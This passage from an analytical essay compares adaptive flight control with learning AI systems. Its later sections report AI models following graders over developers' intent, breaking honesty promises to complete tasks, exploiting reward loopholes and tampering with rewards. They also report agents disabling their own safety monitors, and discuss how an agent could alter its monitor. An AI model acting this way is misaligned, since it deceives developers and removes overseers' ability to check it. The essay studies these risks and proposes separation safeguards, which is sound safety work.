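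Some of the drones oscillated slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the network relies heavily on changes in velocity to work out how the drone responds, so a late measurement gives it wrong information. In another simulation, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, above the training maximum of 5, flew at noticeably the wrong height.

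Other designs keep updating during or between flights. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026), the controller estimates outside forces from recent motion and commands, and the tests included uneven and swinging loads. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a drone whose controller is retrained on its own flight data. After a change to the hardware, two rounds of retraining cut the drone's error from 52 to 24 centimeters, and further rounds cut it to 12.

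*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports tests of online updates in changing wind, near the ground and with a load equal to 20% of the drone's mass. The updated controller had up to 34% less error than a predictive controller with an L1 estimator. But the researchers had to use small update steps on the real drone because its data were noisy. Designers of adaptive laws also have to choose how large to make the updates when they set the speed of adaptation.

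### Training compared with proof

The proof for a single adapted gain covers every value of the unknown constant a, but it assumes that the actuators respond instantly. RAPTOR's training covered only 1,000 quadrotors, but it included motor delays, which the 1980 proofs left out. Its oscillations came from a delay that the simulator left out. Rohrs's objection therefore applies to both methods, because neither protects against behavior missing from the model.

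Eschmann and colleagues use experiments to show that their drones are stable, and they report tracking errors instead of success rates. Even if their ten quadrotors had been a random sample of all designs, and the network had flown every one of them well, it could still fail on up to 26% of designs, at the 95% confidence level. A proof of stability is much stronger than such experiments, within the model it assumes.

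The evidence also doesn't cover long flights. The training sequences lasted five seconds, and the real flights ended after several minutes, when the batteries ran out. The one-gain aircraft flew steadily for almost 20 minutes before it became unstable. RAPTOR's memory probably cannot drift as far as Rohrs's gains did, since networks of this type normally keep their memory values between −1 and 1. But a bounded memory, like a bounded gain, can still settle at a value that makes the loop unstable.

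Simulation can narrow these gaps. Konatala and colleagues had no accepted theory for calculating the stability margins of their Citation controller, so they used a search program to find the combination of modeling errors that made tracking worst, then retuned the controller for that case. They allowed errors of up to 10% in the main aerodynamic coefficients. That range is sensible for an intact aircraft, but damage can easily change a coefficient by more.

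A certifier could accept a learned controller with much less evidence if a verified backup could always recover from its mistakes, as the safety trips are meant to do on the X-62A. The 27 intercepts in 2026 would prove little on their own, because even if all of them succeeded and were representative, the agents could still fail in about one intercept in ten. That failure rate may be tolerable when a failure means a missed intercept and a safety pilot takes over, but not on a damaged airliner, which may have no working backup.

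## Which lessons carry over to AI systems that learn

The X-62A's agents learned between flights, while the Citation's controller learned in the air. AI systems outside aviation also differ in when they learn. In a language-model agent, a large neural network trained on text chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, and receives the results. How much the agent's developers can learn from adaptive control depends first on which part of the agent changes.

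### Three kinds of change

A developer might update the network's weights while the agent is deployed, using data from the agent's own work. The system then fits the definition of an adaptive controller, because its parameters change during operation in response to measured results, and the new parameters affect the next measurements.

Alternatively, the developer can train new weights offline, test them and release them as a new version. The weights stay fixed between releases, so testers can examine the same network that users will get. Air Force engineers did much the same with the X-62A's agents. Training is still a feedback loop, because a score changes the weights and the changed network produces the next actions to score, but the developer can discard the result if the run goes wrong.

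Finally, the weights may stay fixed while the agent accumulates text, such as the conversation so far or notes that it saves for later. The RAPTOR drone controller adapted similarly, using 16 memory values. A saved note such as "skip the tests in this project" is more like the stored gain in the one-gain aircraft than the stored error in a PI controller, because it changes how the agent responds to every later request. But no designer wrote an adaptive law for such notes, so engineers have no equation like k' = x² to analyze.

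An AI system that updates its weights in service is therefore the closest match to an adaptive controller, followed by one that accumulates memory. Even with fixed weights, an agent with memory can behave in ways that depend on its history, and such dependence made adaptive controllers hard to certify. The agent's operator can at least erase the memory, as the Citation's engineers did after each trial.

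### The case for transfer

Annaswamy points out in *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* that both fields update parameters with algorithms similar to gradient descent and use similar tools to analyze convergence and robustness. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. They also note that Feldbaum's conflict between probing and caution reappears in machine learning as the conflict between exploration and exploitation.

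Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, compare how the two fields modify their update rules. Leakage is a clear example. Suppose a program minimizes a loss L by gradient descent, and an engineer adds a penalty σk²/2 to keep the parameter k small. The update becomes

k' = −dL/dk − σk

The last term is the leak from the 1980s. Machine-learning engineers call the penalty regularization. In the one-gain aircraft, the leak caused bursting when the signals carried too little information to keep the gain from falling. If the same thing happens in a network, continued training on narrow data would erode abilities the data do not exercise, and nobody would notice until a task needed them. This is only a prediction from the shared equation.

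Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) combine adaptive control with reinforcement learning in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*. They note that controllers trained in simulation often perform badly in real use because simulators are inaccurate. In their design, reinforcement learning trains an outer controller on a simulated reference system. An adaptive inner loop makes the real vehicle behave like that reference, so the outer controller works with roughly the system it was trained on. They prove that the combination stays stable from any starting state for certain kinds of plant, and they test it on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

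Their inner loop also borrows momentum from machine learning, so each parameter update carries over some of the previous one. Earlier work had shown that this method stays stable when the input signals vary. When they are constant, it takes on the order of 1/√ε steps to get within ε of the best result, compared with 1/ε for ordinary gradient descent. For an ε of one ten-thousandth, that is roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

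This is good evidence that ideas can move between the fields when the plant is a vehicle. But the proof requires measurements of the vehicle's full state and assumes that the control can directly cancel the unknown nonlinear effects. Actuator lag breaks that assumption, as it did in the DADS method. It is also hard to see what reference system an inner loop could impose on a language-model agent's surroundings.

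Those who argue that lessons from adaptive control carry over to AI do not claim that learned controllers already have the guarantees of adaptive ones. In *Lessons from Adaptive Control*, Annaswamy (2023) called machine learning inadequate for safety-critical systems and contrasted an image classifier's accuracy of 85.8% with a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The comparison is loose, because misclassifying one photograph is not a system failure, but good average performance still falls far short of a safety guarantee.

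Annaswamy and Fradkov also consider what happens when a plant changes unexpectedly after a neural controller has been trained to work well on it. They argue from theory, without an experiment, that the resulting loop is highly prone to bursting, and they call its analysis an open problem. However, RAPTOR's network kept drones under control with mismatched propellers, which its training had never included, so an unexpected change does not always cause a loss of control.

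### Missing equations and uncertain errors

The usual stability proofs for adaptive controllers require the designer to know the plant's structure, such as its relative degree and the sign of the control effect. A language-model agent's plant is whatever it acts on, such as a company's software or a customer, and nobody can describe a customer with an equation in which only a few coefficients are unknown.

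The agent's own structure is a second obstacle. The standard proof works because the unknown gain multiplies a signal, so its effect is linear. In a deep network, weights in successive layers multiply one another. For a simple example of what goes wrong, suppose an unknown constant θ acts through its square. The controller uses an estimate q, and the tracking error follows

e' = −me + θ² − q²

The gradient version of the adaptive law is q' = 2qe. With V = e²/2 + (q − θ)²/2, the rate of change is

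V' = −me² + e(q − θ)²

In the linear case the last term cancels. Here V rises whenever e is positive and smaller than (q − θ)²/m, so the proof fails even though the equation for the error is exact. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that theorists have found other adaptive laws for some kinds of nonlinearity. But in much of the work on deep networks, the controller adjusts only the last layer, where the weights still act linearly. Very few results cover the inner layers, which ordinary training of a language model also changes.

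The proofs also depend on a measured error. Annaswamy's 2023 talk distinguishes the performance error, which a controller can measure and must reduce, from the parameter error, which it can change but not measure. A flight controller computes its performance error by subtracting a reference model's roll rate from a gyroscope reading. A language model in reinforcement learning instead gets a score from a grader, usually a program or another model.

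Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A company might reward an agent for closing support tickets because it believes closed tickets mean satisfied customers. If the agent finds a way to close tickets without helping, a higher reward means worse service. This resembles a control effect with the wrong sign, which caused two of the Citation's failures. But an aileron's effect has the same sign on every normal flight, while the link between reward and service can reverse as the agent improves.

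Researchers have not solved this problem. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the aim of proving when agents cannot exploit their rewards.

### Limits and fallbacks

Developers can keep a language model's weights within fixed bounds, as projection does for an adaptive controller's gains, but nobody knows the safe region for those weights. The region may also be narrow in some directions. In an experiment described below, two copies of the same network differed only in a short round of extra training, yet one broke a promise in 87% of trials and the other in 9%. A useful bound would have to be tight enough to exclude one of those copies.

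Designers of adaptive controllers can also set how fast the controller adapts. If the gain changes much more slowly than the aircraft moves, they can analyze the loop with a method called averaging, which ignores fast variations in the adaptation. L1 control instead estimates quickly and then filters the result. New releases of a language model partly resemble slow adaptation, because they are slow compared with any one task. Saved memory does not, because it can change at every step of the task.

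Slow releases also give people time to react. Users learn what a new version will do for them and change their requests, and attackers look for its weaknesses. Gusts, by contrast, do not depend on what a flight controller has learned. The closest case in flight is the F-15, whose pilots unconsciously changed how they moved the stick, which made it harder for the network to learn. An agent with many users faces this problem on a much larger scale.

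Limited authority carries over better. An operator can restrict which accounts an agent may use and how much money it may spend. These limits work whether or not anyone understands the agent's weights, just as the limits on the SLS multiplier work whether or not the adaptation can be trusted. But the effect of a limit is harder to calculate for an agent. Doubling a rocket's gain uses up 6 decibels of gain margin, while permission to run code allows both a harmless calculation and the deletion of a database.

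A fallback is often easier to provide for software than for an aircraft, because many tasks can stop and the developer can restore an earlier set of weights exactly. But restoring the weights does not recall an email or remove notes that the agent saved elsewhere. As with Simplex, the monitor therefore has to act while recovery is still possible. It has to check an irreversible action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it.

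### Training on a faulty signal

In the proofs, the controller reduces the error that it measures. Suppose the gyroscope on the one-gain aircraft reads 1 degree per second too high, so that the controller receives y = x + 1:

x' = x − ky
k' = y²

Substituting x = y − 1 gives y' = y − ky − 1, which is the earlier equation with a steady disturbance of −1. If k starts at 3, the measured roll rate quickly settles near −0.5 and then shrinks to about −0.07 over the next 19 minutes, while the true roll rate goes from −1.5 to about −1.07. The controller appears to be improving because the measured rate is approaching zero, but the aircraft is still rolling through a full turn about every six minutes. Shortly afterward the gain passes 16.2 and the loop becomes unstable. More adaptation cannot correct the gyroscope's bias, but a second gyroscope would reveal it.

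A grader can be biased in a similar way, and a model may learn to follow the grader instead of the developer's intention. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training.

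They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate an example. Each copy then faced coding tasks in which it could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete the task. Each condition had about 300 trials.

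| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training had made the late checkpoint's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader would reward, rather than simply making it less honest. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint.

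Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the conflict was over harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more influenced by documents of any kind. When the researchers trained a model to please a known party, the test correctly identified that party.

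In a separate experiment, they tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The unmodified model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the versions trained to cheat shifted by an average of 86.

These results are strong evidence that training can increase grader-following, but weaker evidence about how often it does, because the checkpoints came from a single run and the trend varied between tasks. The results also do not describe the o3 model OpenAI released, since these checkpoints had no safety training.

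Other experiments had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with built-in loopholes, including one that let models tamper with their reward. Models trained there by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit but found cheating harder to produce than expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In their other experiments, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The rise from 33 to 86 points that Højmark and colleagues found was in a GPT-OSS model, so the effect may be smaller in other families.

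### How far the likeness to drift goes

With parameter drift, an adaptive controller can track perfectly while its gain is wrong. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about grader-following in training. A model that follows the grader and correctly predicts what it rewards can earn the same score as a model that shares the developer's intention, so the score provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

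Control engineers respond to this by varying the commands until only the ideal gains can track them, a method called persistent excitation. Varied training tasks help less if, on every task, the grader gives the same score to a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer's intention. The developer needs tasks where the two models score differently. If the developer corrects the grader to create such a difference, a model that follows graders may follow the corrected one.

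Variety in training could even be harmful. *Physics of RL* describes a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, plausibly because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, unlike a trick learned for one. A toy model is weak evidence about real networks, but it is a good reason not to assume that persistent excitation has a direct counterpart in AI training.

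Beyond this point, drift is only an analogy. For the one-gain aircraft, the equations give the direction and speed of the drift and the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. Nobody has comparable equations for o3's weights, and the experiments did not find a threshold beyond which the model suddenly fails.

The cause may also be different. In the one-gain aircraft, a disturbance pushes the gain up even though the aircraft does not need a higher one. Grader-following may increase because it earns higher scores, in which case the training is working as designed, and the biased gyroscope is a better comparison than the gust. A dead zone would not prevent that increase, because it only stops adaptation to errors small enough to be noise.

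Training can also change a model's goals, whereas an adaptive law usually changes only the gains. In the proof for one gain, the law can alter k but not the reference model xm, so the target stays the same even when the controller flies the aircraft too badly to reach it. In a neural network, the same weights determine both what it aims for and how well it gets there, so a trained agent can become very competent at the wrong task. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, which had worked just as well in training.

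Engineers measured the X-38's stability margins by adding small test signals. Højmark and colleagues similarly changed a model's belief and measured the change in its behavior. Simpler checks, such as counting the transcripts that mention graders, seem less sensitive. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, that count barely separated two checkpoints from the o3 run, which wrote explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Developers could repeat the belief test during training, much as Bosworth suggested feeding a measured margin back into the F-15's adaptation. Using the result as a training signal would be risky, though, because the test would become another grader for the model to satisfy.

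### Monitors within an agent's reach

A Simplex monitor on an aircraft reads sensors and can disconnect the controller. The controller can only send commands to the control surfaces, so it cannot rewrite the monitor. A command can still get past the monitor by accident, as in the simulated roll hardover that never triggered one of the F-15's monitors. Engineers could find such failures by studying how the aircraft moved, because the monitor itself did not change.

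An agent that works on software may also be able to change its own monitor. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their safety monitoring. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

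This breaks an assumption that aircraft designers rarely have to state, which is that the controller cannot alter the monitor. If it can, the monitor becomes part of the plant, and the Simplex safety argument has to cover every state the controller could put the monitor in. Whether the agent meant to escape supervision or only to finish its task makes little difference to that argument.

The remedy is to restore the separation that aircraft have by design. The monitor should run where the agent has no permission to change it and receive its data through a channel the agent cannot edit. The agent should also have no permission to change the switch that stops it or the saved weights that serve as its fallback. An agent whose job includes maintaining these systems cannot be separated from them in this way, so its developer would have to narrow the job or give the monitoring to a system that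 the agent does not maintain.
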